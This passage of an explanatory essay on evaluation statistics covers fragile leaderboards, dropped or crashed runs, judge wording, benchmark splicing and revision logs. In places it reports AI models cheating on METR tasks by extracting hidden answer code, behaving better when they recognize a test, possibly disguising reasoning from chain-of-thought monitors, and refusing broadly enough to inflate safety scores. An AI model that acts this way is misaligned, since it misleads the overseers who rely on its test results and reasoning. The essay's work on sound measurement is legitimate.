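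For a paired safety test with yes-or-no results, the number of dropped results that would change the conclusion can be calculated without the software. Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 prompts, and only the new model fails on 130 of them while only the old one fails on 80. The new model's failure rate is 0.5 percentage points higher, with a paired z-score of 3.5. Removing 24 of the prompts that only the new model fails would make the increase statistically insignificant, and removing 51 would make its failure rate lower than the old model's.

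Those 51 prompts are only 0.5% of the test, but removing that small a share can erase any 0.5-point difference on a yes-or-no test, however strong the evidence for it. So when violations are rare, the percentage removed is a poor measure of reliability, and testers should use the method mainly to find out which items to read. The rise may not mean much if most of the 130 failures come from one badly worded template. But if they come from many unrelated prompts, nobody would have a good reason to delete 51 of them and keep the rest.

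Broderick and colleagues likewise advise against discarding results that fail their check. They suggest treating them as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score θ such that

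P(model i beats model j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The scores measure what users like, not safety. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the shortcut to 57,477 votes from the site. Removing two of them was enough to move one preview version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place.

In both votes, a user preferred a much weaker model to one of the two leaders. One prompt asked how to make Python code that others can install, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Surprising votes have the most influence on a Bradley–Terry score. If a model is expected to win 95% of its contests against a weak opponent, a loss moves its score about 19 times as far as a win.

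Two votes would not have changed the order if the leaders had been further apart. Huang and colleagues widened the gap between the leader and its nearest rival by deleting every contest involving the second-placed model. Changing the leader then required dropping 38 of the remaining votes. When they deleted all contests involving the second to fifth models, it required dropping 63. The narrow margin therefore explains much of the sensitivity, but 63 votes is still only about 0.1% of the original data.

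The team ran the same check on other rankings, including one from basketball.

| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

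MT-bench was much steadier than the arenas. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert judges both help to separate the models. The basketball row shows that first place can be fragile even without careless voters, because the best teams may be very close in strength.

Removing votes at random has a much smaller effect. When the team removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. Its loss of first place in the other 23 is good evidence that the top two models were nearly tied. The site also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, in which models can share a place. It took 29 votes to change which models shared first place in those ranks.

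A developer who claims to have the safest model on a leaderboard is making the same kind of claim, so the margin and the number of results behind it matter more than the rank. The two odd votes do not justify deleting any data. In both cases GPT-5.1, which the team used as a judge, rated the other answer as the one a typical user would prefer, but not all users are typical, and removing votes because they are surprising would favor whichever models were already ahead.

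### Cheating runs in METR's estimate

A tester sometimes has to decide what to do with results that accurately record a model's behavior but are poor measures of its ability. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

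METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all use the same runs. METR does not consider any of the estimates a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

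Discarding doubtful runs requires an assumption about how they would have turned out. Suppose a model attempts a task six times, with two honest successes, one honest failure and three cheating runs. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if the tester discards them and 83% if they count as successes. Discarding them assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs. But it might equally have cheated because it couldn't find an honest solution.

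METR normally makes six runs per task, according to its public tracker. If all six involve cheating, discarding them leaves no data for that task. This happened on several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, so about 30 runs cover that whole range, and a decision about a few of them can change the estimate substantially.

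The 11.3-hour figure is the best choice for the headline because METR chose this scoring method before testing the model. It is also the right figure to chart alongside earlier models scored the same way. But a model that cheats more often scores lower, so the chart could show falling ability when only the cheating rate has risen. The figure also isn't a strict lower limit on ability, because any cheating METR failed to detect would count as success.

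METR used the time horizon, other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. This was sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret the new measurement, its conclusion can't also serve as independent evidence for the trend.

Decisions about what to publish can also select results. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It says the review was meant to catch confidential material and that it did not change its conclusions because of the review. This disclosure is valuable because readers of a series of such posts cannot see any that a developer has blocked.

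### The groups OpenAI dropped

Dropping a whole group of tests can change an average more than dropping a few runs. OpenAI dropped a whole group from its tests of monitorability, which measure how well a monitor model can detect certain behavior in another model by reading that model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The score combines how often the monitor flags the behavior when it is present with how often it raises no flag when the behavior is absent.

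In a section of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card updated on 24 April 2026, OpenAI reports that the model's average monitorability is somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking's and slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Monitorability regressed substantially in two groups of tests, Memory and Agentic Misalignment. The entire decline in Agentic Misalignment came from Anti-Scheming, one of its three tests. OpenAI writes that it will drop Anti-Scheming and Memory from future cards until it has better versions.

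Its reasons come from reading the responses the monitor got wrong. In Anti-Scheming, the monitor looks for suspicious behavior in general, while the grader that supplies the correct answer looks for one specific kind of misconduct. The monitor often flagged reasoning that was suspicious in some other way, and these flags counted as errors. It also missed cases such as a model that attempted misconduct and then admitted it. The test contained few real cases of misconduct, so the detection rate is uncertain.

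In Memory, the monitor often noticed that the model's reasoning used a hint. The grader then found no effect of the hint on the final answer and marked the monitor wrong. OpenAI thinks this mismatch may explain much of the regression, but can't rule out that the model sometimes claims to use a hint when it does not.

These faults are specific and believable, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the bad scores with its explanation. But the faults do not fully explain a decline. GPT-5 Thinking was run on the same tests, so a grading mismatch would explain a lower score for the new model only if that model triggered it more often. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.4's reasoning was much shorter than GPT-5's on both tests, and that monitors generally do better with longer reasoning. Some of the regression could therefore be real.

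Another weakness is that OpenAI examined the errors after it saw the regressions, and it doesn't describe a similar review of the group in which GPT-5.4 improved. If testers look for errors only where scores fall, they will remove those that hurt the new model and keep those that help it.

Dropping low-scoring groups can raise a benchmark average with no change in the model. Suppose a benchmark has ten equally weighted groups, and a model scores 0.80 on eight of them and 0.50 on the other two. Its average is 0.74. If the developer drops the two weak groups, the average rises to 0.80. In general, dropping a fraction f of the groups raises the average by f × (average of the kept groups − average of the dropped groups), which here is 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.06.

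The effect on a trend depends on whether the developer also recalculates the old model's average. Suppose the previous model scored 0.82 on the eight groups and 0.60 on the other two.

| Comparison | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten groups for both | 0.776 | 0.740 | -0.036 |
| Eight groups for both | 0.820 | 0.800 | -0.020 |
| Ten groups for the old model, eight for the new | 0.776 | 0.800 | +0.024 |

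The new model is worse on every group, yet the last comparison shows an improvement.

OpenAI's next two cards do not make clear which comparison it made. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI confirms that it has stopped using both tests and describes the new model's average as comparable to those of the other GPT-5 models. In the GPT-5.6 card, it adds three new tests and describes GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 as similar. Neither card's text gives an earlier model's average recalculated without the dropped tests. OpenAI may have recalculated these averages for its charts, but it does not say so. The descriptions "somewhat lower", "comparable" and "similar" in the three cards refer to averages of three different sets of tests.

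In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports regressions on two health tests, concludes after a manual review that both are genuine, and announces no plans to drop either test. This willingness to report bad results makes it more likely that OpenAI dropped Anti-Scheming and Memory because of their faults. Still, it could easily have published the average with and without those two tests for every model in the comparison.

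### Runs that crash

Suppose a tester starts 100 runs of an agent. Ten crash, and the agent breaks the safety policy in nine of the other 90. Dropping the crashed runs gives a violation rate of 9/90, or 10%, which assumes that they would have produced violations at the same rate as the rest.

Without that assumption, the tester can still calculate limits. If none of the crashed runs would have led to a violation, the rate is 9/100, or 9%. If all of them would have, it is 19/100, or 19%. For v violations and m missing runs out of n started, the limits are

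v/n and (v + m)/n

The gap between the lowest and highest possible violation rates always equals the share of missing runs. Chance error adds to this uncertainty. The ordinary 95% Wilson interval for 9 violations in 90 runs is 5.4% to 17.9%. If the tester instead takes the lower end of the interval for 9 in 100 and the upper end for 19 in 100, the range widens to 4.8% to 27.8%.

Now suppose the previous model had 12 violations in 100 runs and no crashes. The new model's 10% rate looks better than the previous model's 12%, but it could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, depending on how the ten crashed runs would have ended. The new model would be worse if at least four of them would have led to violations. Reporting this tipping point is often more useful than reporting the limits, because readers can judge whether four in ten is believable.

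Whether the simple 10% is fine depends on why the runs crashed. It is fine if the cause had nothing to do with the agent's behavior, such as a power failure in the data center. But an agent can also cause a crash by deleting files that the test software needs or by starting a process that uses up all the memory, and a violation is most likely in those runs. If one model's runs crash more often than another's on the same machines, the model's behavior may be the cause. The log up to the moment of the crash will often show what happened.

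Repeating a crashed run until it finishes does not remove this bias. If harmful behavior tends to cause crashes, the completed repeats will contain too little of it, as the original 90 runs did. METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks, which is reasonable as long as the agent didn't break it. Testers who repeat runs should report the number of repeats for each model.

The same limits work for other kinds of missing answers. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. Models sometimes refuse to answer, which could make them look less knowledgeable than they are. OpenAI therefore reports each score twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as correct, which is the more cautious score for a test of dangerous knowledge.

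### Picking the best run

Crashes remove results by accident, but a tester can also run a benchmark several times and publish only the best score. If the model is unchanged, the runs are independent and the scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard errors better than the true value, the best of five is 1.16 better and the best of ten is 1.54 better.

All the runs use the same items, so the relevant standard error is the one for rerun noise. It was 0.56 points in the earlier example of a 400-item benchmark with a true violation rate of 2.5%. The next table shows the effect of choosing the lowest rate. The last column gives the chance that at least one run looks significantly safer than a precisely known baseline even though nothing has changed.

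| Runs | Average gain (standard errors) | Expected lowest violation rate | Chance of a false "significant" improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.18% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.85% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.64% | 22% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.46% | 40% |

Reporting only the best of ten runs lowers the apparent violation rate by about a third. If the developer does this for every model, the bias largely cancels out when the models are compared. It distorts the comparison most when a new model gets ten runs and the old model's score comes from one.

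Choosing among different versions of a model is harder to judge, because some of the gain is real. Suppose five versions have true scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the test has a standard error of 1 point. The highest measured score will be about 1.3 points above the average of the five. Only a fifth of that gap, or 0.26 points, is real, and the rest is luck. Releasing the version with the highest score is still the right decision, but the developer should publish its score from a fresh run.

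There is evidence of this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a prominent leaderboard. According to Huang and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) identified private testing practices that let large developers of proprietary models report only their best-performing versions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by popularity, so the finding does not show that anyone selects safety scores in the same way. But developers have a similar interest in looking safe, and outsiders usually know even less about how many private safety tests took place.

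### When leaving results out is fair

Testers sometimes have good reasons to exclude results. A prompt may contain a mistake that makes a safe response impossible, or a server may fail before the model has done anything. Parupudi reported dropping two further models because they hung while starting up. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI left one type of instruction out of a separate test of whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. It cites unspecified technical reasons, but it applied the exclusion to all the results in the card, which at least keeps the comparison between models consistent.

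An exclusion is easiest to defend when its cause has nothing to do with the score and the same rule applies to every model. Someone who doesn't know which model produced a result, or whether excluding it would help, should make the decision. Fixing the rules before the first run achieves much of this. For an agent test, a developer might commit to the following:

- We will repeat a run only if the test software fails before the agent's first action, and we will report the number of repeats.
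- A run that crashes later counts as a violation if the log shows one. Otherwise we will treat it as missing and report both limits.
- Cheating counts as failure on a capability test, and we will publish the number of cheating runs separately.
- The published score is the average of all five planned runs.
- If we remove a faulty category, we will give the average with and without it for both the old model and the new one.

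The last rule allows for faults that testers discover only by reading the results. Honesty doesn't require them to keep a test they know is broken. Publishing both averages lets them correct the fault without asking readers to trust that the correction was neutral. The same applies to the choice of start date for a trend line.

Fixed rules can still change an average unexpectedly. OpenAI's monitorability tests require a minimum rate of the behavior being monitored, because a monitor's detection rate means little without cases to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach that minimum on one test, so the test produced no valid data. On another, about promises to continue working in the background, the model misbehaved so rarely that each point on the chart is based on two to five cases. OpenAI attributes the drop in the monitorability score on that test to the few remaining cases being unusually hard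 to detect.

In both cases the rule was reasonable and nobody had to choose the result. But as a model changes, the same rule can remove a test for one model and keep it for another. A developer who compares averages should therefore list the tests that count towards each model's score and compare the models on the tests that count for both.

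## When the benchmark or the judge changes between reports

Two models' scores are comparable only if both models were tested and scored in the same way. A change to the test, or even to the calculations, can move a score by more than the typical difference between two releases.

| What changes | Cheapest way to measure the effect |
|---|---|
| Items | Run an earlier model on the new items |
| Judge | Have the new judge regrade stored responses |
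| Harness or reasoning effort | Run one model under the old and the new settings |
| The old model, as its developer now serves it | Rerun it and compare with its launch score |
| Calculation | Recompute old scores from the stored results |
| The model's ability to recognize a test | Compare its behavior on the test with its behavior in realistic use |

Several of these checks are bridge runs, in which a tester runs one model on both versions of a test to connect the two series of scores.

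### The judge's instructions

The range of 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate comes from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, which varied only the wording of the judge's instructions. Six models each gave one response to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 sets of instructions. Half of the sets asked for a claim-by-claim check and half for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the persona of an experienced safety evaluator. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 sets used the same definition of harm.

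| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Swing (points) | Largest swing from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Scores for four of the six models varied by more than 13 points. Most of the variation came from rewording, which a developer might do without thinking of it as a change to the test. The persona and the claim-by-claim check had much less effect.

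Copyright requests account for nearly four fifths of the total swing when each category's swing is weighted by its number of requests. The harmful rate on these 100 requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 sets, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The headline range is therefore a poor guide to how a judge's wording would affect a test about weapons. The swing for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, though that is still about 40 times the text safety change in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card.

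Using the same judge for both models helps, but the comparison still depends on the judge. GLM-5 looked 7.2 points less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one set of judge instructions and 1.8 points safer under another. Larger differences persisted, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 sets of instructions.

The study has no human grades, so it cannot show which instructions were the most accurate. It also used other judge models, and GLM-5 labeled 14.2% of responses harmful on average, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GLM-5 received only the third wording of each set, which was usually the strictest under Claude, so the gap may come from the wording.

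If only the judge changes, a developer can have the new judge regrade the old model's stored responses instead of running the model again. Because the responses are identical, any difference in scores comes from the judging. People can then grade a sample of the responses the two judges disagree on, which would show whether the new judge is more accurate or just stricter.

### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

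The choice of test items can make a change in a model's habits look like a loss of skill. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tests, one of which asked whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought this result to a wide audience.

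*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out the flaw in testing only prime numbers. On 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A test with only primes therefore gave the March version a high score and the June version a low one. The post concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

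Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. Their revised results work out as follows.

| GPT-4 version | Correct on primes | Correct on composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version's 70.4% on composites seems to contradict the newsletter because the two groups used different composites. The newsletter's test excluded numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version could apparently recognize many of the easy ones.

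The newsletter was right that the original test could not support a claim of lost skill, but it overstated its case in calling the two versions "equally bad". Performance on this prompt did get worse. On the balanced test, the June version did no better than chance. It had largely stopped showing its working, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Neither test shows whether it could still have done the task with a different prompt.

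A safety test made up only of harmful requests has the same defect as the primes-only test, because a model that habitually refuses will score well on it. Chen and colleagues also put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4, which directly answered 21 in March and 5 in June. That drop is too large to be chance, but at least some of the apparent safety gain may be a general reluctance to answer. Over the same period, the share of ordinary opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 23.4%.

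The scoring rule can cause similar trouble. In the same paper, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. According to the newsletter, the June version had started to add text around its code, which made the output fail even if the program inside was correct.

### Harness, effort and the old model

The largest harness effect covered so far is from capability testing. Parupudi found that the model gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89% on the same questions, depending on which of 26 versions of the harness he used. The most important choice was whether the model wrote out its answer or the harness picked the option the model gave the highest probability. Most safety tests score written responses, so this choice doesn't affect them, but agent tests depend on many other settings, such as the tools and the step limit.

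Reasoning effort is one of those settings, and developers report it unevenly. The web version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (2026) lists each model's reasoning level in the capability table but not for the five automated safety tests, so readers can't check that both models used the same level in those tests.

The baseline can also change, because OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models. GPT-5.2's figure for non-violent illicit behavior fell from 7.7% to 0.7%, far more than the slight variation OpenAI warns about.

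A developer could make such shifts much easier to interpret by publishing the launch value next to the new one. Keeping a frozen copy of the old model to retest would help even more. If the frozen copy still gets its launch score but the version customers now use does not, the served model has changed. If the frozen copy's score has moved by more than rerun noise can explain, the test has changed. Outsiders usually can't do this because developers withdraw old versions. In 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months.

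### The reading scores of 1986

School testers have dealt with changing tests for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) surveys what American pupils know. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported that the 1986 results showed large, unexplained drops in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds, and that investigating them had delayed publication by at least four months.

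In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, but not the changes NAEP had made to the assessment since 1984. They wrote that nobody could estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data. No group of pupils had taken the test both with and without the changes.

NAEP used the 1988 assessment to check the 1986 reading results. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the analysts concluded that reading had declined only slightly in 1986 and was back at its 1984 level in 1988. Most of the reported drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Even then, NAEP did not consider the results fully understood and left the 1986 figures out of its trend report. The analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

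One person quoted by Education Week (1988) reasonably objected that if people look for other explanations whenever a test produces a surprise, "it's not doing us much good." An error of the same size in the expected direction might have been accepted as good news. This is a reason to make bridge runs at every change, before anybody knows which way the scores have moved.

NAEP also runs an older series alongside its newer main one. The older series allows direct comparisons back to the early 1970s, but the National Assessment Governing Board notes that the two trend lines don't quite match where they overlap. AI developers could do the same more cheaply, since running a second test takes only computing time. But an old safety test eventually stops being informative, because every model passes it or its prompts have leaked into training data.

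### Splicing two series

When a developer changes a benchmark, it can keep the series readable by following these steps:

1. Keep the old items, judge and harness in working order until the comparison is finished.
2. Run the new model and its predecessor on the new test. This is enough to support a claim about the latest release.
3. Run several earlier models on both tests, and take the difference between each model's two scores.
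4. Subtract the average difference from scores on the new test to put them on the old scale.
5. Add the uncertainty of that average to the error bar of any change that crosses the break.

The OECD's PISA tests compare the school performance of 15-year-olds across countries. *Student performance in PISA 2025* compares that year's results with those of 2022 and with trends over the past decade. The questions change between rounds, so PISA connects the rounds through questions that appear in both. If the shared questions happen to become easier or harder relative to the rest, every country's trend is off by the same amount. The typical size of this mistake is called the link error. Testing more pupils doesn't reduce it, and it doesn't affect comparisons between countries within one round.

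For an AI benchmark with m bridge models, let s be the standard deviation of the differences between their two scores. Then

SE(link) = s/√m

SE(change)² = SE(old score)² + SE(new score)² + SE(link)²

Suppose a new model breaks the policy on 7.0% of the prompts in a new, harder test. The developer wants to compare it with a retired model that scored 6.0% on the old test and is no longer available. Five other models have results on both tests, so each can serve as a bridge between them. The last column of the table gives the new model's estimated rate on the old scale using only that row's model as the bridge.

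| Bridge model | Old test | New test | Difference | New model on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0% | 10.2% | +3.2 | 3.8% |
| B | 6.1% | 11.9% | +5.8 | 1.2% |
| C | 5.2% | 7.3% | +2.1 | 4.9% |
| D | 4.6% | 8.0% | +3.4 | 3.6% |
| E | 4.0% | 8.5% | +4.5 | 2.5% |
| Average | 5.4% | 9.2% | +3.8 | 3.2% |

Violations seem to have risen from 6.0% to 7.0% without a splice, but with one they have fallen to 3.2%, a drop of 2.8 points. A developer who used only model B would report a drop of 4.8 points, and one who used only model C would report 1.1 points.

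The differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If each test has 1,000 independent prompts, chance in the bridge runs contributes about 1.2 points, and real differences in how the models react to the new test contribute about 0.8 (their squares add). Longer bridge runs would reduce only the part due to chance, so reducing the other part takes more bridge models.

| How the developer treats the link | Standard error of the change (points) | z-score for a 2.8-point fall |
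|---|---|---|
| Ignores link error | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| Five bridge models | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| One bridge model | 1.79 | 1.6 |

With one bridge, the fall is no longer significant. In practice, the developer could not calculate the bottom row, because they cannot estimate how much the differences vary between models from a single difference.

The developer could also splice the results by dividing instead of subtracting. On average, the bridge models' rates were 1.7 times as high on the new test as on the old one, and dividing 7.0% by 1.7 gives 4.1%, compared with 3.2% from subtraction. Division can't produce a negative rate, so it is usually safer when violations are rare. If the bridge models' results don't clearly support one method, the developer should report both estimates.

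### METR's bridge runs

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much results can differ between bridge models. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15, revised 53 and moved to different evaluation software. It then estimated new time horizons for 14 of the 33 models in its old series. Its comparison table gives the old and new estimates for seven of them.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
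|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | -35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | -57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If METR had rescaled its old horizons using only GPT-5, it would have multiplied each one by 1.55, compared with 0.43 using only the November GPT-4. On a log scale, the seven changes average out to a 4% fall, with a 95% interval from a 37% fall to a 46% rise.

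The average change is not a good way to link the two series either. Results fell for both old models and rose for all five newer ones, so no single factor can convert one series into the other. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different difficulty distribution. It considers the new suite an improvement but accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

METR did not rerun the three oldest models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), which would have needed major changes to the agent software. It put their old values into a "stitched" trend without adjustment, and the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because the oldest models have the most influence on the slope of a long trend and their values are the same in both fits.

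METR handled the change of software more convincingly, because it tested that change separately from the change of tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. In paired tests, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software, and individual horizons changed by between -35% and +34%. On the new suite, three models had almost the same horizon under both systems. METR concludes that the software explains only a small share of the revisions.

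### Replacing a test that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when nearly every model gets a near-perfect score, so it can no longer show improvement. Replacing a saturated test is reasonable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card is a fairly good example of how to do it. OpenAI replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongReject, a public benchmark, with a harder one in which an attacker adapts over a whole conversation. It also ran GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new test, and reports a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

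These comparisons are sound for this one test, because all three models took it. But the card doesn't repeat the two older models' scores on the StrongReject test, so a reader can't link the old series of scores to the new one or check whether the two tests rank the models' safety in the same order. OpenAI could have added those scores without more testing if it had kept them.

A harder replacement can also favor new models if its designers choose items that older models failed. OpenAI built its set of difficult conversations from cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose an old model has a 50% chance of breaking the policy on each of 400 borderline prompts and never breaks it on any others. A developer runs the model once and makes a new test from the roughly 200 prompts it failed. The old model's recorded violation rate on this test is 100%, but a second run would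 give about 50%, and so would a new model with identical behavior. If the developer used the recorded responses as the baseline, violations would seem to have halved.

Rerunning the old model on the new test removes that part of the bias. Rerunning doesn't help if the new model is equally unsafe but fails on different prompts, because a test made from the old model's failures contains few of those prompts. Designers can reduce the problem by drawing cases from several models, including the newest. OpenAI doesn't say which models its cases came from.

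Replacements sometimes also change what counts as a failure. OpenAI's standard tests judge only the final response in a conversation. Its newer tests with simulated users judge every assistant message and report the share that complies. If each message independently has a 2% chance of breaking the policy, that share is 98%, but about 18% of conversations with ten assistant messages would contain at least one violation. A report that switches between per-message and per-conversation rates should state the change, because the violation rate can differ ninefold for the same behavior.

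Google DeepMind is more cautious, warning in its model cards for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that results are not comparable with earlier cards. The warning is honest, but it does not show whether the revisions moved scores by a hundredth of a point or by ten points.

If Google ran both models in each comparison on the revised tests, each change in its tables is valid, and only the longer series is broken. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card leaves some doubt about this, because its table compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro, while a footnote to the tone row describes a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The footnote is probably left over from an earlier card. Google could remove these doubts by publishing the previous model's rate on both the old and new versions of each test.

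### Corrections and revision logs

Sometimes the test and the responses stay the same and only the calculation changes. METR fits each model's results with a curve that has two parameters, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. It meant to choose the values that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but its software also subtracted a penalty of β², which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

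A strong model succeeds on most of the available tasks, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest of them, and a shallow curve exaggerates its horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. On METR's curve, with slope β, its horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 9.3 hours if β is 0.9 and 11.3 hours if β is 0.8.

METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The penalty had tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so the mistake also made the growth trend slightly too steep.

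More revisions of this size are likely. METR tried other reasonable curves, some of which would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. In one check, it changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were better, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to fit a few failures on easy tasks. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

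METR's public tracker has a dated list of updates, including the March correction, and keeps the original 2025 series available next to the current one. METR also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can recompute the values. But the list describes the correction in one sentence and doesn't give the old and new figures. Someone who copies Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes from the January post gets a value that METR has since revised.

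A more useful revision log would have a row for every affected result, as in this invented example.

| Date | Result | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Model C, fraud | 3.1% | 2.6% | Judge counted text quoted from the prompt as a violation |
| 4 May | Model D, fraud | 2.2% | 2.1% | Same |

Both corrections are small, but together they reduce model D's improvement over model C from 0.9 points to 0.5. A reader who saw only the new values could not tell that an earlier announcement had overstated the gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card has this problem. It records that OpenAI updated the section on reasoning tests on 24 April but doesn't show the earlier version.

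By the time a publisher stops believing a value on a public page, people will already have quoted it. Leaving the old value visible, with a clear label and a link to the correction, lets them find out that it has changed. The case for hiding it, as NAEP did with its 1986 results, is that people may otherwise go on quoting it.

### When a model recognizes the test

A new model may also behave better on a test because it can tell it is being tested. Suppose two models each break the policy on 5% of prompts that seem real and never on prompts they recognize as tests. If the old model recognizes 20% of the benchmark's prompts and the new one recognizes 60%, their violation rates on the benchmark will be 4% and 2%. The developer would report that violations had halved, although users would see no difference.

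Bridge runs can't correct for test recognition, because they measure how the old models react to a test, and the new model may be the only one that recognizes it. A change of harness can make recognition more likely if the new simulated files or company names look more artificial than the old ones.

Recent model cards offer suggestive evidence that recognizing a test could affect a model's safety score. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. One of the three concerned how often the model is overseen. The model's results on other situational awareness tests were inconsistent. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI warns that evaluations could overestimate a model's alignment if the model learns to disguise its reasoning when it knows it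 is being monitored. Neither card shows that recognizing a test improved a published safety score. Recognition could also worsen a score if a model treats a scenario as fictional and the harm in it as unimportant.

The best way to separate recognition from a real gain is to write a second version of the test that makes the same requests without the cues a model could recognize. The next table gives invented results for 1,000 prompts from each version.

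| | Old model | New model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 6.0% | 3.0% | -3.0 |
| Realistic version | 6.5% | 6.4% | -0.1 |

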